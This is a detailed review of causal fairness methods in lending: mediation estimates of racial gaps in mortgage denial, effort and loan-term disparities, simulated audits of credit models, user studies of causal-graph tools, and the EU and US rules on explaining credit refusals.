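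The careful borrowers from the previous section provide a counterexample. Their repayment depends only on carefulness, which nobody records, so the direct and indirect effects of citizenship are both zero. The paper's stated conditions hold because citizenship is unrelated to carefulness, but its formulas give a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +2.

The New York data lack the applicant's real credit score, the obvious hidden cause. Rajamanickam estimated it from the interest rate if the lender made the loan, and from the lender's stated reason for refusal if it did not. The estimated score is therefore partly a consequence of the decision, although the graph forbids any arrow from the decision back to the applicant's finances. Rajamanickam expects errors in the estimated score to make the indirect effect look too small. That is reasonable for random errors, but these errors depend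 on whether the lender refused the loan, and they could just as easily make the credit-score path look too strong.

The graph also places neighbourhood upstream of race. If race influences where people can live, neighbourhood is a mediator, and Rajamanickam accepts that the indirect effect would grow and the direct effect would shrink. The four figures for separate mediators are even less reliable, because the method ignores arrows between the mediators. Income is part of the debt-to-income ratio, so some of the 2.4 points may be due to income.

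Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a lower bound on the natural direct effect. The proof combines an inequality for relations that curve upwards with one for relations that curve downwards. Only straight lines satisfy both, and for them the inequalities become equalities. In a sensitivity analysis, a hidden cause could erase the direct effect if it were linked to both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.1 would bring the lower end of the interval to zero. The racial gap and the differences in finances that accompany it are well established, but the claim of at least 1.9 points of direct discrimination is not.

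### How far rejected women are from approval

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* compares how much rejected women and men would have to change to get a loan. Its mortgage data cover 3,794 women and 5,401 men, with almost identical default rates of 6.9% and 6.8%. Effort is the smallest change in an applicant's attributes that would reach the approval threshold, with each attribute weighted by how hard it is to change. Plain effort is calculated as if the attributes were independent. Causal effort includes only the changes the applicant makes directly, and the learned graph is used to calculate how those changes affect other attributes.

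The analysts trained a logistic regression to predict repayment and treated everyone below the cut-off as rejected. Rejected women were further from approval than rejected men, even when the model satisfied standard parity criteria such as equal approval rates. The gap is usually measured as the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people below any given level of effort. Under equal approval rates, it averaged 0.125 over five runs but varied by 0.093 between runs, so its size is uncertain.

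All the borrowers in the file had received loans, and the model classified 72% of them correctly. Only 7% defaulted, so the model would have refused at least 21 of every 100 borrowers who in fact repaid. At least three quarters of the "rejected" group were therefore good borrowers, so the group's distance from approval may be weak evidence about people whom lenders turn away.

The analysts then retrained the model with a penalty on the average effort gap between women and men.

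| Penalty | Cut in the average gap | Separation of the two groups | AUC | Risk-adjusted return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.126 | 0.724 | 0.115 |
| Plain effort, largest penalty | 60% | 0.066 | 0.722 | 0.103 |
| Causal effort, smallest penalty | 91% | 0.108 | 0.669 | 0.037 |
| Causal effort, largest penalty | 96% | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.040 |

The causal version looks far more effective, at the price of a less accurate model and a return that falls by about two thirds. But much of its advantage may be an effect of scale. In a logistic model,

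causal effort = plain effort / γ

where γ depends on the graph and the model's weights and is the same for every applicant. Training can therefore shrink the average gap by choosing weights that raise γ, which reduces everyone's effort without bringing women and men closer in relative terms. The separation measure doesn't change when all efforts shrink in proportion. Under the smallest causal penalty it fell by only 14%, while the average gap fell by 91%.

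The formula also means that the main finding doesn't depend on the graph's arrows. If rejected women need 20% more plain effort than men, they need 20% more causal effort under any graph of this kind. The finding does depend on the difficulty weights. For one rejected applicant with an income of $92,000, the analysts list five improvement plans with nearly equal effort, from 0.159 to 0.160, although one requires $7,000 more income and another $99,000 more.

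Arrows matter more in another test, which compares each rejected borrower with a counterfactual twin of the other sex. The arrows from gender determine the twin's attributes, so a missing arrow from gender to income would give a woman's male twin her own income and hide part of the difference. The strongest penalty removed 99.7% of the difference between borrowers and their twins, while AUC fell only from 0.724 to 0.723. The paper warns that an effort gap does not prove unfair treatment, because one group may be further from the approval threshold for reasons that affect repayment.

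### Loan terms as part of the decision

A lender can treat applicants unequally through the loan terms it sets, even if it approves everyone. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) separate an applicant's own attributes from loan terms such as the amount, duration and repayment instalments in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*. They assume a graph with arrows from sex to the applicant's attributes, the loan terms and the outcome, from the attributes to the terms and the outcome, and from the terms to the outcome. They specify no arrows within a group of variables, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether history causes income or the reverse.

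The trained neural network runs in both directions, from recorded values to noise terms and back, so the three-step counterfactual calculation can use it to find the loan terms a woman would have received as a man. The total disparity lets her other attributes change too, while the direct disparity holds them at their actual values. The table shows the median change in loan terms for women.

| Data | Term | Total disparity | Direct disparity |
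|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages, 2017 | amount | +$29,460 | +$6,650 |
| Texas mortgages, 2017 | amount | +$19,430 | +$2,670 |
| Home Credit | amount | +7,886 rupees | −817 rupees |
| Home Credit | annuity | +1,008 rupees | +716 rupees |
| German Credit | amount | +253 marks | +165 marks |
| German Credit | duration | +1.3 months | +0.5 months |

Majumdar and colleagues then estimated how outcomes would have changed if men and women had received each other's loan terms. In the mortgage data, where the outcome is whether lender and applicant agreed on a loan, larger amounts for women would have reversed only 0.3% to 0.4% of the agreements. In German Credit, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid on women's terms, while 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. In Home Credit, 2.3% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, and none of the men who repaid would have defaulted.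 They conclude that repayment outcomes don't justify the smaller loans to women, and that the larger loans to men may have harmed some of them.

The 8% is less dramatic than it sounds. German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, and more men repaid than defaulted, so the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes.

As a remedy, the researchers gave men the loan terms they would have received as women. In German Credit, the bank's estimated loss on male defaulters fell by 19% and men's interest costs by 21%. In Home Credit, the reductions were 1.5% and 7%. Part of the reduction comes from smaller loans, which carry less interest and leave less to default on. A man who needed the full amount might not consider the change a benefit.

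They also propose a risk score that averages the predicted chance of default over a fixed set of loan terms, so that an applicant doesn't look riskier just because lenders used to offer people like him harder terms. In German Credit, men looked riskier under the past terms than under this score.

This interpretation assumes that the lender controls the terms, but applicants usually say how much they want to borrow. If women asked for smaller loans, the arrow from sex to loan amount would partly describe applicants' choices, and the table would not show that banks were more cautious with women.

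Majumdar and colleagues assume there are no hidden causes, but HMDA data have included the debt-to-income ratio only since 2018, according to Rajamanickam, so the 2017 mortgage files lack it. Existing debt could influence income-related attributes, the loan amount and the outcome. That makes the direct disparities less reliable than the total ones, because estimating total disparities doesn't require holding attributes fixed.

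Majumdar and colleagues point out that a lender could check the counterfactuals, because these change only the loan terms. The lender could offer the new terms to a small group of borrowers and see whether repayment changed as predicted.

### A simulated audit of three models

Karvanen and colleagues knew the true graph because they invented it. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to train the three default-risk models described at the start. Model A had unrestricted inputs, model B excluded gender and ethnicity, and model C used only the non-sensitive direct causes of default. The auditor could see the models' predictions but not how they worked.

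The audit repeated these steps for each of 1,000 simulated applicants:

1. Draw 1,000 sets of hidden values that are consistent with everything recorded about the applicant.
2. Set gender and ethnicity to one of their possible combinations, and hold the non-sensitive direct causes of default, such as income and education, at their recorded values.
3. Recalculate the remaining attributes, such as marital status and address.
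4. Ask the model for the probability of default.
5. Repeat for every combination and subtract the lowest probability from the highest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no difference at all | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Applicants with a difference below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median difference | 0.00031 | 0.00032 | 0 |
| Largest difference | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

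The audit flagged models A and B. For most applicants, predicted risk differed very little between combinations, but for one applicant model A's prediction differed by 57 percentage points. An audit needs many cases to find such people. A random sample of ten applicants would have a 54% chance of including nobody for whom model B's difference reached 1 percentage point.

Model C's perfect result follows from the definition of fairness. The audit holds fixed all the attributes C uses, so C's prediction can't change, whatever the equations are. Under plain counterfactual fairness, which lets income and education respond, C would probably fail if gender or ethnicity affected either of them.

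Model B would pass the audit if the graph had no arrows from gender or ethnicity to the attributes that the audit recalculates. Model A has gender and ethnicity among its possible inputs, so an auditor could look for part of its failure without a graph, by changing those two inputs and holding the others fixed.

Karvanen and colleagues argue that a fair model should be fair under every reasonable causal model, so failure under one is enough to show that it isn't fair in general. A simulated audit is therefore a good way to find faults in a lender's model without access to customers' data. But a failure is only as convincing as the causal graph used in the audit. A lender could answer, for example, that the arrow from ethnicity to address is wrong for its applicants. A pass is even weaker evidence, because the model might still fail under another reasonable graph. All three models were trained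 on simulated applicants, so the results don't measure how common such faults are among real lenders.

The individual differences are also approximate. In a separate test with ten variables and nine of them fixed, 1,000 draws gave a distribution noticeably different from the true one, and the error became small only with a million draws. The credit audit used 1,000 draws with thirteen attributes fixed. The resulting error could change the 0.57 somewhat, but it wouldn't affect the zero for model C.

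### Counterfactual fairness on real credit data

Rajamanickam's claim that a review of 414 articles found no application of counterfactual fairness to real credit data covers work up to 2024. More recent studies have come close. Majumdar and colleagues calculated counterfactual loan terms for individual borrowers in four real datasets, and the effort study constructed a counterfactual twin for each rejected mortgage borrower. Both studies used the same three-step calculation on real credit records, but for loan terms and effort rather than the approval prediction.

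The claim should therefore be narrower. Neither study tests whether a model a bank uses would have approved the same person if their sex or race were different. Rajamanickam's mortgage study doesn't either, because its outcome combines many lenders' decisions and it estimates group averages.

Published accounts from inside lenders also give no fairness result for a lender's own applicants. Rajamanickam is vice-president for artificial intelligence at Hudson Valley Credit Union in New York, but used only public data and writes in a personal capacity. The accompanying software, CausalFair, is meant for small banks and credit unions, and analysed the New York sample in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. Allegro Pay uses its graph for stress tests, and the Shiga Bank study explained firms' credit ratings and included no protected attribute.

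### Do the differences come from the data or the graphs?

| Study | Source of the graph | Finding | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanickam | drawn from background knowledge | 1.9 of 7.9 points of the racial gap are direct | a hidden cause of finances and denial; an arrow from race to neighbourhood |
| *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* | learned, with some arrows fixed | rejected women need more effort than men | different difficulty weights; data on people whom lenders really rejected |
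| Majumdar and colleagues | assumed | women get smaller loans, without a repayment reason | applicants choosing the amount themselves |
| Karvanen and colleagues | known, because they invented it | two of three models are unfair | for model B, no arrows from gender or ethnicity to the recalculated attributes |

In the mortgage studies, most of the gap between groups passes through applicants' recorded attributes. The rest, the direct share, is 23% for race and denial in New York in 2022. For sex and loan size, it is about 23% in New York and 14% in Texas in 2017. The two New York figures match by coincidence, since they concern different groups and outcomes.

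In German Credit, the direct share of the gap in loan size between men and women is about 65%. Majumdar and colleagues used the same graph for all their datasets, so the contrast with the mortgage files must come from the data. It may reflect how German banks treated women, or only which attributes the files record. A "direct" effect includes any effect that passes through an unrecorded attribute, so a file with less relevant information tends to show a larger direct effect.

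The studies also seem to disagree about whether fairness reduces accuracy or profit. The effort penalties reduced one or the other, while Majumdar and colleagues report gains for both banks and borrowers. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure the loss of accuracy path by path. They train a predictor without constraints, then remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects one after another, training a new predictor each time. At each step they record how much the error rises and the gap between groups falls. The result depends on the order of removal, so they average over all six orders, as in a Shapley value. They tested this on three datasets, including the public UCI Credit data, and concluded that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict.

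That conclusion is compatible with the gains that Majumdar and colleagues report. Plečko and Bareinboim restrict a predictor, which can't make it better at predicting the recorded outcome, while Majumdar and colleagues change the loan terms, which may change the outcome itself.

Loan size is the clearest case of studies disagreeing because their causal graphs differ. In the effort study's data, women's mortgages are on average about $30,500 smaller than men's, close to the median disparity of $29,460 that Majumdar and colleagues found in New York. Majumdar and colleagues treat loan size as the lender's decision and read the difference as possible discrimination, while the effort study treats it as something the applicant can change, and its improvement plans for rejected borrowers include asking for a smaller loan.

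## Explaining the graph and how it was made

Bank staff and applicants usually see only the finished causal graph. It doesn't show that an arrow would reverse if credit history were measured in months, or that an analyst chose to treat loan size as the lender's decision. In a few studies, researchers have observed people using these diagrams, and in others they have tested whether causal diagrams help people make better choices.

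### What bank staff made of FairHIL

The workshops behind FairHIL took place at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, in separate online sessions for the six loan officers and the six data scientists. An automatic discovery algorithm produced the graph that the researchers showed them, as Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues (2021) report in *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency*.

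Both groups saw value in the graph and asked how the researchers had created it. One data scientist noticed that gender affected the decision through the bank's credit risk level, and then asked how the bank calculates that level. A loan officer asked whether users could take gender out of the graph if they didn't want it. In FairHIL, hiding a node changes only the picture, though the officer could not tell this from the diagram. In D-BIAS, deleting an arrow makes the program generate a new dataset without that influence.

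Nakao and colleagues then added explanations of how the graph was made and tested the new version with 17 of the bank's employees (8 loan officers and 9 data scientists). All had at least a master's degree. Each spent an hour with a researcher, thinking aloud while working through ten tasks.

All eight loan officers found the graph very intuitive, but five had trouble with the idea of a "target", the column that the model predicts, and four had trouble with "sensitive features". They often took both terms to mean any attribute that mattered to the decision. Six officers praised the gold highlighting of sensitive attributes, so at least two of them had trouble with the concept it marks. An officer who reads gold as "important" will wrongly conclude that gender and citizenship are important to the bank's decisions.

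One loan officer said the graph made it clearer that age matters more than gender or citizenship. The officer already believed this from experience and called the graph "like a confirmation". The graph was based on the same bank's decisions, so it naturally agreed with what the staff remembered. That agreement is some evidence about how the bank decides, but not about whether older or younger people are more likely to repay. Nobody showed the participants a graph with a wrong arrow, so we don't know whether they would have noticed one.

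Nakao and colleagues did not measure whether people succeeded at their tasks, because they consider fairness too subjective. That is a fair reason not to grade people's judgments of fairness, but whether they read the graph correctly can be checked. The diagram determines which attributes would change if citizenship changed, and the study didn't ask participants about this. Participants also rated the mental effort as fairly high.

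No applicants took part in these sessions. Stumpf and colleagues ran similar workshops with 12 members of the public in the United States, Britain and Japan, followed by an online study of 388 people, but they describe showing a causal graph only to the bank's staff. How a rejected applicant would read one is therefore unknown.

### Silva and D-BIAS against automatic tools

Yan and colleagues measured Silva's success by comparing it with AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that calculates fairness measures automatically. Thirty university students completed the study, half of whom had some background in machine learning. Each used one tool on the dataset about earnings above $50,000 and the other on data about graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, then named the attributes that they thought caused bias.

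The researchers scored the answers with an F-score, which combines the share of the attributes a student named that were biased with the share of all the biased attributes that the student found. Silva's users averaged 0.63 and the toolkit's users 0.35. Students without a machine-learning background did about as well as the others.

This is weaker evidence for causal graphs than it looks, for two reasons. Silva's users could also save groups of attributes and compare fairness measures across three models, so the graph may not account for the whole effect. The marking also depended on a moral judgement. In the Berkeley task the accepted answer was that admissions showed no gender bias, which follows if the path from sex through choice of department is acceptable. Chiappa and Isaac point out that one can reasonably disagree about that path. A student who understood the graph perfectly but thought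 the path unacceptable would have lost marks.

Ghai and Mueller tested D-BIAS on eight graduate students and two software engineers, who also used a tool that removed bias at the press of a button. All ten completed five tasks with D-BIAS, such as choosing directions for the lines that PC had left undirected, although a moderator was available to help throughout. They rated D-BIAS significantly higher than the other tool for trust, accountability and how well they understood the result, but lower for ease of use, and they found it more tiring.

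The automatic tool was imaginary, and Ghai and Mueller gave it the same results that D-BIAS achieves at its best, so that only the experience of using the two tools would differ. The extra trust in D-BIAS therefore can't have come from better results. It presumably came from seeing the arrows and being able to change them. That control can do harm, however, and Ghai and Mueller showed that a user could widen the gap between the shares of men and women earning over $50,000 from 19 to 37 percentage points by strengthening two arrows.

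### Liking a graph and reading it correctly

In *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems* (2021), Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, who helped build Silva, watched 12 undergraduates look for bias while thinking aloud. Each student used two of three tools: Silva, AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, which lets people change a record and see how the prediction changes.

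Eight of the students used Silva, and six of them rated its causal graph highly. Two misunderstood the relationships in the graph, did badly on the questions and became frustrated. The students who read the graph correctly gave more accurate answers and rated Silva higher. The sample is small, but it shows that some university students misread the graph even after watching a tutorial video.

Students who rated the graph highly still preferred whichever other tool they had tried, because Silva took more effort. The extra effort led to more accurate findings, though mistakes were common with every tool. On the researchers' measure of false findings, Silva's users scored 0.54, compared with 0.75 for AI Fairness 360 and 0.89 for the What-If Tool.

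Gu and colleagues also reviewed the comments from the earlier comparison with AI Fairness 360. One participant had written that the graph helped them see there was no direct dependency between sex and admission. They read the diagram correctly, but their conclusion holds for the university only if the algorithm didn't miss an arrow, and they could not have told that from the diagram.

### Whether causal diagrams improve decisions

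Psychologists have tested causal diagrams on choices outside lending, with discouraging results. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 Americans how a new student should avoid gaining weight. The options were walking for half an hour every weekend, eating a healthy diet, avoiding friends, and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

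| What people saw with the question | People | Chose the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 573 | 88.8% |
| A text about the causes of weight gain | 572 | 82.7% |
| The same information as a causal diagram | 573 | 80.1% |

About 50 more people answered wrongly with the diagram than with no information. This may be because its arrows had only plus and minus signs, which didn't show that diet matters more than a weekly walk.

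A further experiment, on managing diabetes, compared people with and without personal experience of the disease. The diagrams helped those without experience and raised their confidence, but made those with experience do worse and feel less confident. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues ruled out a general inability to use causal diagrams as the explanation. They suspect the effect depends on how familiar people feel with a subject, whether or not they know much about it.

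If the pattern carries over to lending, a graph would be more useful to an applicant who doesn't know how scoring works than to an experienced loan officer. That is a guess, because none of these experiments involved credit. But banks have so far used the graphs differently, since FairHIL's designers showed theirs to staff.

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, argues that earlier experiments gave diagrams too little chance to help. In one study of body weight, the wrong answers included ordering takeaway pizza and fast-forwarding through television adverts, which people can reject without a diagram. Müller chose a subject that few people know, the trimming of horses' hooves, and offered several treatments. Most of them would help, but some removed the root cause and others only the symptom. Some participants saw diagrams with detailed mechanisms, and others saw simpler ones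 or none.

Detailed diagrams made people slightly less sceptical of treatments that work indirectly, but people still preferred treatments that fix only the symptom. In lending, the missed-payment flag is a symptom, and an applicant who sees an arrow from it to the score may put all their effort into getting the flag removed.

However, Müller cites a 2013 study in which causal diagrams helped both expert clinicians and novices look for more informative symptoms when diagnosing mental disorders. The task required knowing which symptoms came from the same mechanism and so added little information to one another, and the diagram showed this. A fairness question about paths is closer to this task than to the advice for Jane, so a graph may help more with it, though nobody seems to have run that experiment.

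Müller's review also suggests that when a diagram splits one arrow into several steps, people may judge the cause to be weaker or less certain. Replacing citizenship → income with citizenship → type of job → income doesn't change the total effect, but viewers may think the disadvantage is smaller. Paths that viewers are meant to compare should therefore have about the same level of detail. More detail can also give people a false sense of understanding.

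### What to record about the graph's origin

The FairHIL participants asked how the graph had been made. Without knowing this, people cannot see most of the errors described in earlier sections. The explanation needs to include at least the following.

| What to record | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Which applicants the records cover | Records of accepted applicants alone can create or hide links |
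| Variables left out, including unrecorded ones | Family wealth could explain a link that looks like cause and effect |
| The source of each arrow: the model's formula, arithmetic, the order of events, a named expert's reason, or an algorithm | A viewer can rely on an arrow from the formula far more than on one from an algorithm |
| The algorithm and its settings, including any arrows that the analyst forced or forbade | A different significance level or penalty can give a different graph |
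| The units of each variable, and any rescaling | Some algorithms reverse arrows when the units change, and line thickness may change too |
| Rival graphs that fit as well, and the conclusions that differ between them | Advice to an applicant may hold under one graph and fail under another |
| Test results, with the number of independences that the graph implies | A graph that implies none will pass every independence test |

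An explanation of the graph that covers only legally protected attributes will leave some readers unsatisfied. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people without AI expertise to judge the fairness of a credit-rating model trained on German Credit. Many of the attributes the participants chose to protect are not mentioned in any discrimination law. People like these would also want to know about the arrows into and out of income or savings.

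### A sample for the invented lender

Very little of this has to be technical. Suppose the invented lender ran PC on all its applications, got a triangle of lines without arrowheads, and settled the directions by asking its staff. A note for loan officers could read:

> This diagram shows why applicants who are nationals tend to get higher scores than those who are not. It covers everyone who applied to us, including the people we turned down. We are sure of the two arrows into the score because they come from our scoring formula, which adds 2 points for each year of credit history and 1 point for each 100 euros of monthly income. The formula does not use citizenship. We are less sure of the other three arrows, which are about applicants' lives. A computer program found that citizenship, credit history and income go together, but it could not work out which affects which. We put citizenship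 first because we mean citizenship at birth. We drew the arrow from credit history to income because two loan officers told us that some local employers check credit records before they hire, but it may point the other way. Our records could not have shown these three arrows to be wrong, so they are not proven. We have no record of family wealth or of bank accounts abroad, and either could change the diagram. In our records, non-nationals score 9.5 points less on average. About 3.5 of those points come through income if the arrow from credit history to income is right, and about 7 if it points the other way.

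A separate sheet for data scientists can give the remaining technical details. The graph was made with the PC algorithm, using partial-correlation tests at the 0.01 level. History is measured in years and income in hundreds of euros a month, and the coefficients come from linear regression.

The lender can check whether an officer understands the diagram by asking a question with a right answer, such as what happens to an applicant's credit history and score if their pay rises by 100 euros a month. According to the diagram, the history stays the same and the score rises by 1 point. An officer who says the history will also grow has read the arrow backwards. The question takes a minute to ask, and it would have revealed far more about FairHIL or Silva than a rating of how intuitive the graph looked.

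### Causal Cards

The note describes a graph, but an auditor or a manager usually wants to know about a particular claim. *Causal Humility* proposes a form for such claims, the Causal Card. An analyst fills one in when sharing a causal finding outside the technical team, so that readers see the doubts along with the result. The right-hand column shows how the invented lender might complete the card's six fields.

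| Field | What it covers | Entry for the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | the decision, the people affected and the exact claim | Loan approvals, all applicants. Claim: most of the 9.5-point gap between nationals and non-nationals is unfair |
| Causal representation | the graph or graphs, and whether they came from experts, data or both | Two graphs that differ in the arrow between history and income; lines from PC, directions from staff |
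| Consequential assumptions and omissions | whatever would change the conclusion if it were wrong | Paths through income are acceptable; no hidden common causes; no data on family wealth or foreign accounts |
| Stability and contestability | whether the finding survives under plausible alternatives | 6 unfair points under one graph, 2.5 under the other |
| Epistemic status | stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved | Assumption-sensitive |
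| Governance response | what the organisation will do about it | Don't publish the claim; report the range; ask the credit bureau for data on foreign accounts |

The three labels describe how well the evidence supports a claim and have no numerical cut-offs. If the invented lender's card claimed that a longer history raises income, it would need the third label, "unresolved", because the records fit either answer. *Causal Humility* treats "unresolved" as a legitimate result, provided the card also explains what remains open and what evidence might settle it.

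The last field separates the evidence from the decision. A bank may have good reasons to change its model before anyone has settled whether the arrow is correct, for example if the possible harm is serious and the change costs little. That decision doesn't make the claim stable, so the card shows both the decision and the status of the claim.

*Causal Humility* fills in a card of its own for the comparison of PC, GES and FCI on the income dataset. The card gives the status "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" to a single claim about four attributes, which blurs the distinction between the two labels. A separate card for each attribute would have been clearer. The card also omits the algorithms' settings and the units, so a lender would need to attach an account of how the graph was made.

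The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the cards on users yet. It also offers no general rule for deciding which rival graphs are plausible enough to list, and that choice largely determines the label. For example, an analyst who leaves the reversed arrow off the invented lender's card could call the claim about unfairness stable. The paper warns that an organisation may understate its doubts to approve a system or exaggerate them to delay repairing one. Someone outside the team that built the model should therefore choose the rival graphs, or at least be able to add to them.

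### What a lender must explain by law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of this phrase on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because the agency's automated check rated the customer as not creditworthy enough.

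The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in the data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

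This right applies to decisions that a machine makes on its own. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So the duty may remain even if a loan officer signs off on every score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027.

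These rules concern what the lender did with the applicant's data, so the relevant diagram is the graph of the model. For the invented lender, that graph has two arrows into the score, with weights 2 and 1, and can be described in one sentence. A graph learned from applicants' records might show a path from citizenship to past refusals, which would be important for the lender to investigate, but it would not describe the procedure the lender applied to this customer.

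In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Saying that the applicant fell short of the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

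The commentary gives two example methods for choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The non-national with 2 years of history and an income of 2,000 euros a month scored 34 with the invented lender, below the pass mark of 45.

| | Points for history | Points for income |
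|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 4 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 11 | 23.75 |
| Average of applicants who just pass | 11.2 | 23.8 |

Under either method, the short credit history is the first reason and the low income is the second. The lender doesn't need a causal graph to find these reasons, and the direction of the arrow between history and income doesn't affect them. Citizenship can't appear in the notice because the formula doesn't use it, although it accounts for a 9.5-point difference between the average national and the average non-national. A truthful notice can therefore leave out what a regulator looking for discrimination would most want to know.

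### Why the lender refused, and what would change its answer

Applicants are likely to read a reason as advice. If the letter names a short credit history, the natural response is to build a longer one. But a reason for a refusal and a way to reverse it are different claims, and they need different evidence. For the applicant who scored 34:

| What the lender tells the applicant | What it needs to know | If history causes income | If income causes history |
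|---|---|---|---|
| "Your credit history cost you more points than your income" | the formula and a comparison group | 7 points against 3.75 | the same |
| "We would have approved you if your file had shown a longer history" | the formula | 5.5 more years | the same |
| "We will approve you once you have built a longer history" | the formula and the arrows between attributes | 4.4 more years | 5.5 more years |
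| "We will approve you if your pay rises enough" | the formula and the arrows between attributes | 1,100 euros more a month | 550 euros more a month |

Raising the applicant's history, the main reason for the refusal, to the average of all applicants would not reverse the decision. An increase from 2 years to 5.5 would add 7 points and bring the score to 41. Even if the longer history also raised the applicant's income, the score would reach only 42.75.

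The second row is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice had in mind, and the lender can work it out exactly by changing one field and running the model again. The third row is a prediction about a person's life. The two figures match only if the attribute affects none of the model's other inputs. When history raises income, changing the history field alone overstates how long the applicant has to wait. When income lengthens history, the one-field method gives the right waiting time but a pay rise twice as large as the applicant needs.

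The wording of a letter can separate a statement about the model from advice to the applicant. "Our model would have approved a file like yours with 7.5 years of credit history" is true under either graph. "Wait four and a half years and apply again" depends on an arrow that the lender has never tested, and if the arrow pointed the other way, an applicant who followed this advice would still be refused. A careful lender would give the figures that work under both graphs, 5.5 more years of history or 1,100 euros more a month, and add that its formula and pass mark may change before the applicant reapplies.
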